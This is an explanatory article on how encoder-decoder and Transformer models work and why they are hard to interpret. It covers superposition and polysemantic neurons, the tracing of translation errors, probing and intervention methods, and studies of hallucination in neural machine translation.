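# Why sequence-to-sequence models are hard to interpret, and how researchers probe what they learn

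## Encoders, decoders and attention: how sequence-to-sequence models work

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one sequence of symbols and produces another. The sequences are usually sentences, and the best-known use is translation. Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, lists other uses, including speech recognition, dialogue and labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The input and output may differ in length and word order.

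Sequence-to-sequence models learn from pairs of inputs and outputs, and no one programs the rules for turning one into the other. Whatever rules a trained model follows are encoded in its weights, often millions of numbers, and researchers have put much work into recovering those rules. The architecture itself is simple enough to follow by hand on a short sentence.

### One sentence through an encoder and a decoder

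In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained models to turn English statements into questions. For the input "your zebra does read . QUEST", the correct output is "does your zebra read ?". The model should form a question when the last input symbol is QUEST and repeat the statement when it is DECL.

Each item in the sequence is a token, a unit that the model handles as a whole. In these experiments, the tokens are words, punctuation marks and the two task symbols. The model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary, here a list of 256 numbers. Training sets these numbers along with the model's other parameters.

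The first of the model's two networks, the encoder, takes the tokens in order. As it goes it updates a second vector, also of 256 numbers, called the hidden state, which holds what the network has computed so far. Call the starting state $E_0$ (often all zeros). From $E_0$ and the vector for "your" the encoder computes $E_1$, from $E_1$ and the vector for "zebra" it computes $E_2$, and so on until QUEST gives $E_6$. In the simplest design the update is

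$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, and $W$, $U$ and $b$ are weights. The function tanh squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The same weights serve at every position, which is why the network can process a sentence of any length. A network that feeds its own state back into itself in this way is a recurrent network.

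$E_6$ is all that the second network, the decoder, receives about the input. The decoder is also recurrent, with weights of its own. It combines $E_6$ with a start symbol to compute its first state, $D_1$, and from $D_1$ it computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If training has worked, "does" comes out as the most probable word. That word then becomes the decoder's next input:

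| Step | Previous state | Previous word | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $E_6$ | start symbol | does |
| 2 | $D_1$ | does | your |
| 3 | $D_2$ | your | zebra |
| 4 | $D_3$ | zebra | read |
| 5 | $D_4$ | read | ? |

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong. In the input, "does" follows "zebra", so a decoder that merely copied the input would produce "does" a second time. The model can store the fact that it has already produced "does" only in the decoder's state.

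Many models have a special end token in their vocabulary, and generation stops when the model produces it. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used one so that the model could assign probabilities to outputs of every possible length.

### Training, and choosing the output words

The decoder's step-by-step probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$:

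$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training raises this probability for the correct outputs. In practice, it does so by minimizing the probability's negative logarithm, called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. On the zebra question, a network that spreads its probability evenly over 75 words, the size of McCoy and colleagues' vocabulary, gives each of the five correct tokens a probability of 1/75. Their joint probability is $(1/75)^5$, and the loss is about 21.6. If each correct token had a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.5.

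Gradient descent moves the model from the first number towards the second. For every weight, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. McCoy and colleagues did this for at least 30,000 batches of five examples, drawn from a training set of 100,000. On half of the examples, the decoder received the correct previous word as input instead of its own guess, which is called teacher forcing. The procedure adjusts weights by comparing word probabilities and contains no explicit rules about auxiliary verbs or questions.

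A trained model gives probabilities, and a search method uses them to choose the output sentence. Greedy search takes the most probable word at each step, as in the table above, but it can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a decoder gives "do" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "does" 0.4. The most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "do" and 0.9 after "does". Greedy search picks "do" and ends with a sentence of probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although starting with "does" could have given one of probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

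Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial sentences at once. At each step it extends every one of them with every word in the vocabulary, then discards all but the best few. A beam of width 2 would keep both "do" and "does" in the example and find the better sentence. In Sutskever and colleagues' translation experiments, widening the beam from 1 to 2 raised their best system's BLEU score from 33.0 to 34.5, and widening it to 12 added only 0.3 more. BLEU measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

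Neubig describes how wider beams favor short sentences. Each additional word multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below 1, so short sentences have an advantage, and a more thorough search is better at finding them. A common remedy is to divide the log probability by the length of the sentence. When variety matters more than the single best answer, as in conversation, the system can instead draw each word at random according to its probability.

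### Simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs

The update rule given earlier defines a simple recurrent network, or SRN. SRNs have trouble with long sentences because the training signal from an error late in the sentence passes back through every intermediate state, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is one half, about a millionth of the signal remains after twenty steps, which is too little to be useful for training.

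Two other recurrent units avoid much of this with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies into its state. A gate value near 0 blocks a number and a value near 1 lets it through. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) first computes a candidate state $\tilde h_t$, much as an SRN would, and then mixes it with the old state:

$$h_t = z_t * h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) * \tilde h_t$$

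The long short-term memory unit (LSTM) keeps two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t \qquad h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the candidate, and the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ control how much of the old cell state to keep, how much of the candidate to add, and how much of the result to pass on.

People often treat the two designs as interchangeable, but the LSTM can count without limit, while the GRU can count only within a fixed range. The GRU's weights $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ always add up to 1, so its new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 and stays in that range. The LSTM's gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are independent. If both are 1 and the candidate is 1, the cell state grows by 1 at every step.

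Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, tested whether networks learn this counter in training. They trained small networks to recognise strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM stayed correct up to 256 of each, and a plot of its cell state showed the counter rising during the a's and falling during the b's. The GRU failed within its training range, where from 39 a's onwards it also accepted strings with one b too many. On a random test set the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%. The LSTM eventually failed too because its counter was slightly inaccurate, adding perhaps 0.99 for each a but subtracting 0.98 for each b. Counting the words in a sentence amounts to tracking their linear positions, so McCoy and colleagues suspected that the choice of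 recurrent unit might affect which grammatical rule a model learns.

### Translation and the attention mechanism

Sutskever and colleagues showed in 2014 that the plain encoder and decoder could compete with established translation software. Their four-layer LSTMs represented each source sentence with 8,000 numbers, whatever its length. On a standard English-to-French test, five such models together scored 34.8 BLEU, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system, an older kind of software that translates by stitching together short phrases. Feeding in the source sentence backwards raised a single model's score from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation for this, but suggested that reversal puts the first words of the source next to the first words of the translation, which gives training some short connections to start from.

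Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that squeezing a whole sentence into one vector was a bottleneck. They let the decoder draw on all of the encoder's states. Before each output word the model computes a fresh vector,

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_i[j]\, E_j$$

where $E_j$ is the encoder's state at position $j$ and $\alpha_i[j]$ is the weight of that position for the $i$-th output word. This is attention. The vector $c_i$ becomes an additional input to the decoder's state $D_i$.

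Suppose that an encoder has produced three states of two numbers each, $E_1 = (2, 0)$, $E_2 = (0, 1)$ and $E_3 = (1, 3)$, and that the weights for the next output word are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then

$$c = 0.7\,(2, 0) + 0.2\,(0, 1) + 0.1\,(1, 3) = (1.5,\ 0.5)$$

The result lies closest to $E_1$, which has the largest weight, with some of the other two mixed in. The weights change for the next output word, so $c$ changes too.

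A small additional network scores each encoder state against the decoder's current state, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0 would give the weights above). The scoring network trains together with the rest of the model, without labels showing which words correspond. Some versions compute the weights from the decoder's state alone. McCoy and colleagues call this location-based attention, as opposed to the content-based kind just described.

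Bahdanau and colleagues trained a model with attention and one without on the same data. The model with attention scored 26.8 BLEU and the other scored 17.8, and the gap was widest on long sentences. In one example, the model without attention correctly translated about the first half of a definition of a doctor's right to admit patients. It then translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French that means "depending on his state of health".

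A model could still translate well despite the bottleneck. A single reversed LSTM from Sutskever and colleagues scored 30.6 on the same test without attention, while Bahdanau and colleagues' best model scored 28.5 after longer training. The LSTM was much larger and had a larger vocabulary, so this comparison cannot settle what attention contributes. The comparison within Bahdanau and colleagues' own experiment is cleaner. Because attention weights line up output words with input words, reading them as explanations is tempting but disputed.

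### The Transformer

Recurrent networks must process a sentence one token at a time, which is slow on hardware built for parallel computation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removes recurrence but keeps attention. It still has an encoder and a decoder, but during training each computes its vectors for all positions in a sentence in parallel.

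Its central operation is self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence draw on each other. From the vector at each position the model computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "read" in the zebra sentence, it multiplies the query for "read" with the key of every token in the sentence, which gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. With all queries, keys and values stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

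$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, a region where gradients become too small to train with. The weighted sum is the same as in the formula for $c_i$, with values in place of encoder states.

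Each such operation is called a head. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads side by side, each with its own weights, so that different heads could pick up different relations between words. A layer consists of these heads followed by a small network that processes each position separately. The encoder and decoder each have six layers, and each layer takes in the vectors from the one below.

In the decoder, self-attention can use only the output tokens produced so far. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, and softmax turns those into zeros. Each decoder layer also has cross-attention, where the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder. Cross-attention serves the same purpose as Bahdanau and colleagues' mechanism. The design has 144 heads in total, and for a six-token input the encoder's 48 heads alone compute 1,728 weights. This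 volume may be one reason researchers can inspect every number in the model and still not understand it.

Self-attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the model adds sine and cosine values to each token's vector based on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues also used pieces of words as tokens instead of whole words, with about 37,000 pieces for English and German together. Their model can therefore output a rare name as a series of pieces, whereas Sutskever and colleagues' system output a placeholder for any word outside its 80,000-word vocabulary.

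The Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. Part of its appeal was that self-attention connects any two positions in one step, whereas in a recurrent network, information from the first word has to pass through every state in between to reach the last.

### The same design for dialogue and stories

Encoders and decoders are not specific to translation. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained the same recurrent design on conversations, with the conversation so far as the input and the next reply as the output. One of their models trained on chats from a computer helpdesk. Another trained on 62 million sentences of film subtitles, where they assumed that each line answers the one before. The subtitle model reached a perplexity of 17, against 28 for a model based on counts of five-word sequences.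 Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Adding attention made no significant difference here. Vinyals and Le noted that predicting the next line is only a stand-in for what people do when they talk, which is to exchange information over a longer stretch.

Sequence-to-sequence models needed more adapting to generate stories. *Story Generation from Sequence of Independent Short Descriptions* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) still treated the task as a kind of translation, using GRUs with attention to turn about five picture captions into a story of similar length. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) moved much further from translation, using 303,358 stories collected from an online forum where users post a premise and others write stories to fit it. The premises average 28 words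 and the stories 734, so the decoder has to produce mostly content that isn't in the input.

Fan and colleagues used a convolutional encoder and decoder, so each vector depended on a window of neighbouring words. The decoder also had self-attention, which let it use words from further back. A separate model first wrote a premise, and the sequence-to-sequence model then wrote a story from it. Human judges preferred these stories to ones written without a premise 67% of the time. Searching for the most probable sentence helps in translation, where the target is fairly definite, but the most probable story is dull. Because beam search produced short, generic text, Fan and colleagues instead drew each word at random from the ten most probable candidates.

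### From encoder-decoder models to large language models

The dominant design today drops the encoder. A large language model is usually a Transformer decoder without cross-attention, trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token. The input and output form one sequence. Given "your zebra does read . QUEST", such a model would continue with "does your zebra read ?", using self-attention to access the statement directly. Unlike an encoder, the usual version of this design cannot include information about QUEST in the vector for "zebra", because QUEST comes later.

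Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, argue that the field made this switch without a rigorous comparison. They trained both kinds of model at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion weights, on the same 1.6 trillion tokens. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently during initial training. After further training on instructions, the encoder-decoder models did as well or better on various tasks and ran considerably more efficiently. Separate encoders therefore remain at least a research option, and the case against them is weaker than their decline suggests.

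Translation, conversation and story generation once had separate systems, but that division has largely gone. Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, test large language models on both translation and open-ended writing in one benchmark covering 30 languages. Marco, a translation system described in the papers of WMT (2025), the annual machine translation conference, builds on a large language model. Inputs have also become longer. Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the conference's main competition now uses whole documents of several paragraphs as inputs. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) surveys work with large language models and finds that research on generating narratives lags behind research on understanding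 them, for instance in its use of narrative theory.

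## What makes these models hard to interpret

### What people could read in a phrase-based system

Phrase-based translation software, which sequence-to-sequence models replaced, keeps what it has learned in a table that a person can open and read. Each entry pairs a short run of foreign words with a short run of English words and gives the pair a probability. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, compared several ways of building the table. The method that did best starts from sentence pairs in which other software has already matched up the individual words. It collects every pair of phrases whose words match only each other, and then it counts:

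$$\phi(f \mid e) = \frac{\text{count}(f, e)}{\sum_{f'} \text{count}(f', e)}$$

Here $e$ is an English phrase and $f$ is a foreign one. If "this is" appears in ten of the collected pairs, and eight of those pair it with "das ist", the entry for "this is" and "das ist" is 0.8.

To translate a sentence, the software searches for the English output with the best total score. The score is a weighted sum of the log probabilities from the phrase table, the log probability of the output under a separate model of fluent English, a penalty for reordering, and an adjustment for length. A toy system translates "das ist ein kleines Haus" as "this is a small house" with a score of −28.92, of which −27.09 comes from the fluency model and −1.83 from the phrase table. Given "ein Haus ist das", it produces "a house is the". It produces "this is a house" when the reordering weight is set to zero, so the reordering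 penalty caused the error.

These phrase-based systems were only partly readable. From 320,000 sentence pairs, Koehn and colleagues extracted about 3.2 million phrase pairs, even with phrases limited to four words. The resulting table was too long for anyone to read through, and it included fragments such as "house the". When they kept only phrases that form grammatical units, over 80% of the table disappeared and the translations got worse. German "es gibt" and English "there is", for example, are useful translations of each other, but neither is a grammatical unit. The table therefore didn't describe the grammar of either language, though an engineer could use it to trace a bad output to a bad entry. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) make a similar point about older language software in general. Such software often used features that people understand,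 such as word classes, and in theory one could read off how much weight each received, but they question how feasible this was in practice.

End-to-end training removed both the table and the named features. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) measured six weaknesses of neural translation and named interpretability as a seventh that they did not test. They wrote that the reason for a particular word choice is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values". Mistakes also became harder to spot. Given an unfamiliar German verb meaning "closed in on", their phrase-based system left it in German, while their neural system translated it as "stabbed". The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2020) attributes the difficulty to the hidden states, long lists of numbers with no obvious connection to the structures of language.

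### Many neurons per property, many properties per neuron

Suppose a researcher wants to find where the zebra model from the previous section stores the fact that its subject is singular. The model's hidden state has 256 coordinates, or neurons, but trained networks rarely store a fact like this in one neuron that holds nothing else. Lee, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model* that storing the identity of a single word took 15 to 25% of a network's neurons, and that some of these neurons switched to a different function a few steps later.

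A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. Its proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of hidden states and letting the directions overlap.

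*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with three colours in two dimensions. One way to fit them in is to space the directions evenly around a circle, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The state is the sum of the directions for whichever colours are present. To read a colour back, multiply the state by that colour's direction, coordinate by coordinate, add the results, and replace any negative total with zero (an operation called ReLU):

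| Colours present | State | Red readout | Green readout | Blue readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is perfect when only one colour is present. Two colours weaken each other, and all three cancel out, leaving the same state as no colours at all. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together. The first neuron takes the value 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue, so it responds to every colour, and someone who watches only that neuron cannot tell green from blue.

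*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training produces such arrangements. The experiments used small networks and artificial data. In one, the network had only two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were sparse enough, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

What a researcher can recover from such a state also depends on the readout. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a single number that stores two features as the first minus the second. A readout with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once they are sparse enough, because a positive number then nearly always means the first feature is active and a negative number means the second is. A linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are, so a researcher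 who tried only linear methods would conclude that the network represents both poorly.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. If two neurons represent two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there are no more features than neurons. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of directions. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

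Some neurons appear to combine unrelated concepts only because they respond to a word with several meanings. A neuron that is active for both a lender and a riverside, for example, may only be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this on 407 ambiguous words in nine Transformers. In every model, neuron activity was more similar for the same word in two meanings than for two words with the same meaning. But when they corrected the standard score for neurons that track word forms, only about 10% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in GPT-2 lost the label. They call this estimate conservative, but it still leaves most of the polysemantic neurons in need of another explanation.

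These models would still be hard to interpret neuron by neuron even if superposition turned out to be rare. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as one subtype of distributed representation, the older and broader idea that a network encodes things in patterns across many neurons. In any distributed representation, a list of what each neuron responds to is a poor guide to what the network represents.

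### An output word as a nested function

A recurrent decoder also spreads its computation over time. Write $E$ for the encoder's final vector and $s$ for the start symbol. Let $G$ be the GRU update, which takes a state and a word and returns the next state, and let $w$ return the highest-scoring word for a state. The first three steps are then

$$D_1 = G(E, s), \qquad D_2 = G(D_1, w(D_1)), \qquad D_3 = G(D_2, w(D_2))$$

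and the third output word is $w(D_3)$. Lee and colleagues write out the first two words as functions of the encoder's vector alone. The same substitution gives the third:

$$y_3 = w\Big(G\big(\,G(G(E,s),\, w(G(E,s))),\;\; w(G(G(E,s),\, w(G(E,s))))\,\big)\Big)$$

$G$ appears seven times. It would appear 31 times in the formula for the fifth token, the question mark in the zebra example, and over a million times in the formula for the twentieth. The computer avoids this growth by calculating each state once and storing it. A person who wants to know how $y_3$ depends on $E$ has to deal with the whole expression, and each $G$ in it stands for four equations. One is the weighted average of old state and candidate given earlier, and the other three compute what goes into it:

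$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \qquad r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t * h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps numbers to the range 0 to 1. The gate $r_t$, which the previous section left out, controls how much of the old state $h_{t-1}$ goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The old state is used in four places, two of which set gates that then act on that same state.

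Even if we ignore the nesting, a single state such as $D_1$ is hard to interpret. In the zebra question, the decoder outputs "does" at this step, and the word scores computed from $D_1$ reveal little else. But $D_1$ must also contain whatever the decoder needs to produce "your", "zebra" and "read" later, since without attention the decoder has no further access to the input. $D_1$ must also include information about which step the decoder has reached, because the weights are the same at every step.

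Lee and colleagues chose a task that makes the problem acute. They trained a GRU model without attention on pairs of consecutive lines from books or song lyrics, and added to each input a word and the position where it should appear in the output. The model put the word in the right place about 98% of the time. If the requested position is the sixth, the encoder's vector has to go through six updates, keep the word out of the first five positions, and then give it a higher score than some 20,000 other candidates. The numbers in the third state therefore have their main effect three steps later.

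Transformers don't pass a single state from word to word, so they lack this form of nesting. But their stacked layers create another form, and the models still take their own output words as input.

### Output words that become inputs

The $w$ terms in the nested formula are words the model has already produced, so a close choice between words early on can change the rest of the sentence.

*SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows how one word choice can change the rest of a summarizer's output. The tool displays the inner workings of a sequence-to-sequence model and lets a user force it to output a particular word, after which the model continues on its own. In one example, the input was a news sentence about a Russian defence minister who called for a joint front against terrorism. When the user replaced "for" with "on" in the summary, the model added the phrase "on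 world leaders", which kept the sentence grammatical. Depending on such local choices, the summary ranged from five to thirteen words. The alternatives often had fairly high probabilities, so a summary may be long because of one early choice between words that were almost equally likely.

Feedback also complicates experiments on the input. If a researcher changes an input word and the eighth output word changes, the new input may have affected the eighth word directly, or it may have changed an earlier output word that then affected the eighth. The researcher can separate the two effects by forcing the model to keep its original first seven output words, but the model might not have produced those words for the new input.

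The fed-back words matter more in some tasks than in others. When Lee and colleagues replaced them all with random words, their model still put the requested word in the right position 98.0% of the time, so the counting must have happened in the hidden state. The test scored only that word, and the rest of the sentence may well have suffered. In ordinary translation, the evidence suggests that the fed-back words do matter. Ferrando, in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, describes experiments by Voita and colleagues in which a translation model relied less on the source sentence, and more on its own earlier words, the further it got into a translation.

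### Five stages that can cause the same error

Strobelt and colleagues divide the work of a translation model with attention into five stages: encoding, decoding, attention, next-word prediction, and search. An error at any of these stages can produce the same wrong sentence. One of their case studies shows what it takes to find the stage that caused the error.

A small German-to-English model is given the sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means "The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets." The model outputs "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", which omits "dunkel" ("dark"). An analyst checks each stage in turn. She can't read a hidden state directly, so she looks up the 20 most similar states in a store computed from 50,000 training sentences and reads the sentences they came from.

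| Stage | What the analyst examines | What she finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | Training sentences with states most like the one for "dunkel" | Mostly similar uses of "dunkel" |
| Decoding | Training sentences with states most like those at "gets" and "streets" | "Dark", "darker" or "darkness" tends to come next |
| Attention | The source word with the most weight after "gets" | "Dunkel", by a wide margin |
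| Prediction | Probabilities of the word after "gets" | "To" slightly ahead of "dark" |
| Search | Partial translations considered by beam search | "Dark" is never among them |

She then forces the model to write "dark" after "gets", and it completes the translation correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search most likely caused the error, because the beam was too narrow to keep a word that would have led to a more probable sentence overall.

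The diagnosis is fairly convincing, but calling this a search error is partly a choice, because the prediction stage ranked the wrong word first. With better probabilities, even a narrow beam would have found the right sentence. The checks on the encoder and decoder also depend on a person's impression of 20 similar sentences. The closest states for "dunkel" included a few odd ones, which the analyst had to judge harmless.

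Tracing is easier when people know what the model should be doing. Strobelt and colleagues also examined a model that rewrites dates one character at a time, turning "March 21, 2000" into "2000-03-21". After the letters "Ma", the most similar training examples were split almost evenly between March and May. The encoder's states for the two months then diverged at the letters that differ, and the attention focused on those letters. A person can check this quickly because the rule for converting dates is well known, but no one has a comparable specification for translating a novel.

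Even this division is harder to make in large language models without an encoder, because the same layers process the source sentence and the translation. An analyst can no longer rule out the encoder as the source of a problem and then examine the decoder.

### Depth and size

Many accounts attribute the difficulty to size, although the best-known translation models did not simply grow. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), for example, says that predictions are hard to explain because models have tens of thousands of neurons and millions of parameters. The figures for the first two models below come from Sutskever and colleagues and from Vaswani and colleagues. The third is the largest of the nine models that Ait Hou and Hwa examined, and developers have since released much larger ones with public weights.

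| Model | Year | Layers | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM translator | 2014 | 4 encoder, 4 decoder | 384 million |
| Transformer, larger version | 2017 | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | 213 million |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2023 | 80 | 70 billion |

The 2017 Transformer translated better than the LSTM with 45% fewer parameters. Most of the LSTM's parameters were entries in its large word tables, and only 64 million belonged to its recurrent layers. The Transformer used a smaller vocabulary of word pieces, so its tables were much smaller, and its layers had about 175 million parameters, almost three times as many as the LSTM's.

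Even small models are hard to interpret. A GRU encoder and decoder of the size that McCoy and colleagues used has fewer than a million parameters, but nobody could tell from reading its weights which rule it follows for forming questions. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested their models' behaviour instead.

Larger models take more work to interpret. LLaMA-2-70B has 28,672 neurons in the part of each layer that follows the attention heads, or about 2.3 million over its 80 layers. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than four years, working nonstop. Single neurons may also become less informative as models grow. Ait Hou and Hwa switched off neurons that respond to only one meaning of a word by replacing their values with averages. In models of up to 345 million parameters, this changed the output three to five times as much as switching off the same number of other neurons.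 In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. They did not run the experiment on their largest model, so it is unclear whether the decline continues.

### What it can mean to interpret a model

People may have quite different goals in interpreting a model. Some want to predict what it will do with sentences nobody has tried. *Translating Neuralese* (2017), a paper about putting the vectors that networks send each other into words, aims in part to help people predict a model's behaviour and diagnose its errors. To test a prediction, a researcher states the rule that the model seems to follow, finds new inputs for which a rival rule would give a different output, and runs the model on them. This requires no access to the weights, but success on one kind of sentence is weak evidence about others.

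To find out what information a hidden state contains, other researchers usually train a small classifier to read a property, such as the tense of a verb, from the model's states, and test it on sentences it did not see in training. A high score shows that the states contain the information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov and Glass describe a study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues in which a classifier read the correct tense from a translation model's encoder about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. Shi and colleagues place this kind of result near the lower end of their scale of claims about a feature. The upper end, an explanation of what the network computes, requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

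Such a change is an intervention, and claims about causes need this kind of evidence. Setting the toy system's reordering weight to zero and forcing the word "dark" were both interventions. Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Belinkov and Glass report that Giulianelli and colleagues altered a recurrent network's hidden activations partway through a sentence whenever a classifier misread whether the subject was singular or plural. The network then made fewer agreement errors, and the effect lasted for the rest of the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues did not report whether the change damaged the model's other predictions, so it is unclear how precisely they had isolated grammatical number.

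Explanations that look right can be especially misleading for these models. Ferrando cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's computation. A picture that links each translated word to its source word is highly plausible because a human translator would draw the same links. But the model may not have relied on those links, and asking more people whether the picture looks sensible won't show whether it did.

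## Unexplained errors in translation, dialogue and story generation

Neural models introduced errors that nobody could trace to a bad entry in a phrase table, including fluent translations unrelated to the source, replies that would fit any conversation, and stories that repeat without advancing.

### Translations unrelated to the source

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word hallucination for translations that are "completely untethered from the source material". It also reported that inserting one extra token into a sentence that the model translates well can produce them.

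*Hallucination*, an online summary of this research, describes the procedure. The researchers took the extra token from lists of the 100 most common tokens, the 100 rarest, 100 of middling frequency, and punctuation marks. They inserted it at the beginning, at the end, in the second-to-last position, or at a random point in the middle. They then compared the new translation with the original one, using a variant of BLEU that counts only shared words and word pairs. They classed the new translation as a hallucination if it scored 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning the two translations had almost no words in common.

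The main model had an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention. On a German-to-English test set, the procedure produced hallucinations for 73% of sentences with greedy search and 48% with beam search. A small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. These figures measure how fragile the models were under a deliberate search for failures, with more than 1,200 possible insertions per sentence, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would have seen a hallucination.

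Agarwal and colleagues found signs of hallucination in the attention weights and in measures of the decoder's stability. This suggests that hallucinations may occur because a small disturbance grows at every step until the decoder's state has little to do with the source. But when the researchers replaced the LSTM with a recurrent unit that cannot behave chaotically, hallucinations became significantly more common, according to *Hallucination*. Instability is therefore probably not the only cause, although the new unit may have weakened the model in other ways. Adding perturbed sentences to the training data was the most effective remedy, but it mostly helped with perturbations that used the kinds of tokens and positions the model had seen in training.

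*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) looks for causes in the training data. It separates hallucinations that appear when a sentence is perturbed from natural ones, which occur on unaltered sentences. It links the first kind to memorization. A model has memorized an example if it translates it well only when trained on it. The more strongly the models had memorized an example, the more often perturbing it produced a hallucination.

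For the natural kind, the researchers added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to a training set of 160,000. As *Hallucination* recounts, the pattern of the mismatches affected the type of error:

| Mismatched pairs added to the training data | Typical error on the affected sentences |
| --- | --- |
| 21 source sentences, each repeated 1,000 times with different wrong translations | Repeated phrases |
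| 21 wrong translations, each repeated 1,000 times with different source sentences | Natural hallucinations |

Scores on the ordinary test set hardly changed, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed the problem. Such mismatches are common in training data scraped from the web.

During training with teacher forcing, the decoder learns to continue from correct words, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that this mismatch, called exposure bias, contributes to hallucinations when a model translates text from a different domain than its training data, such as a medical leaflet when the model was trained on news.

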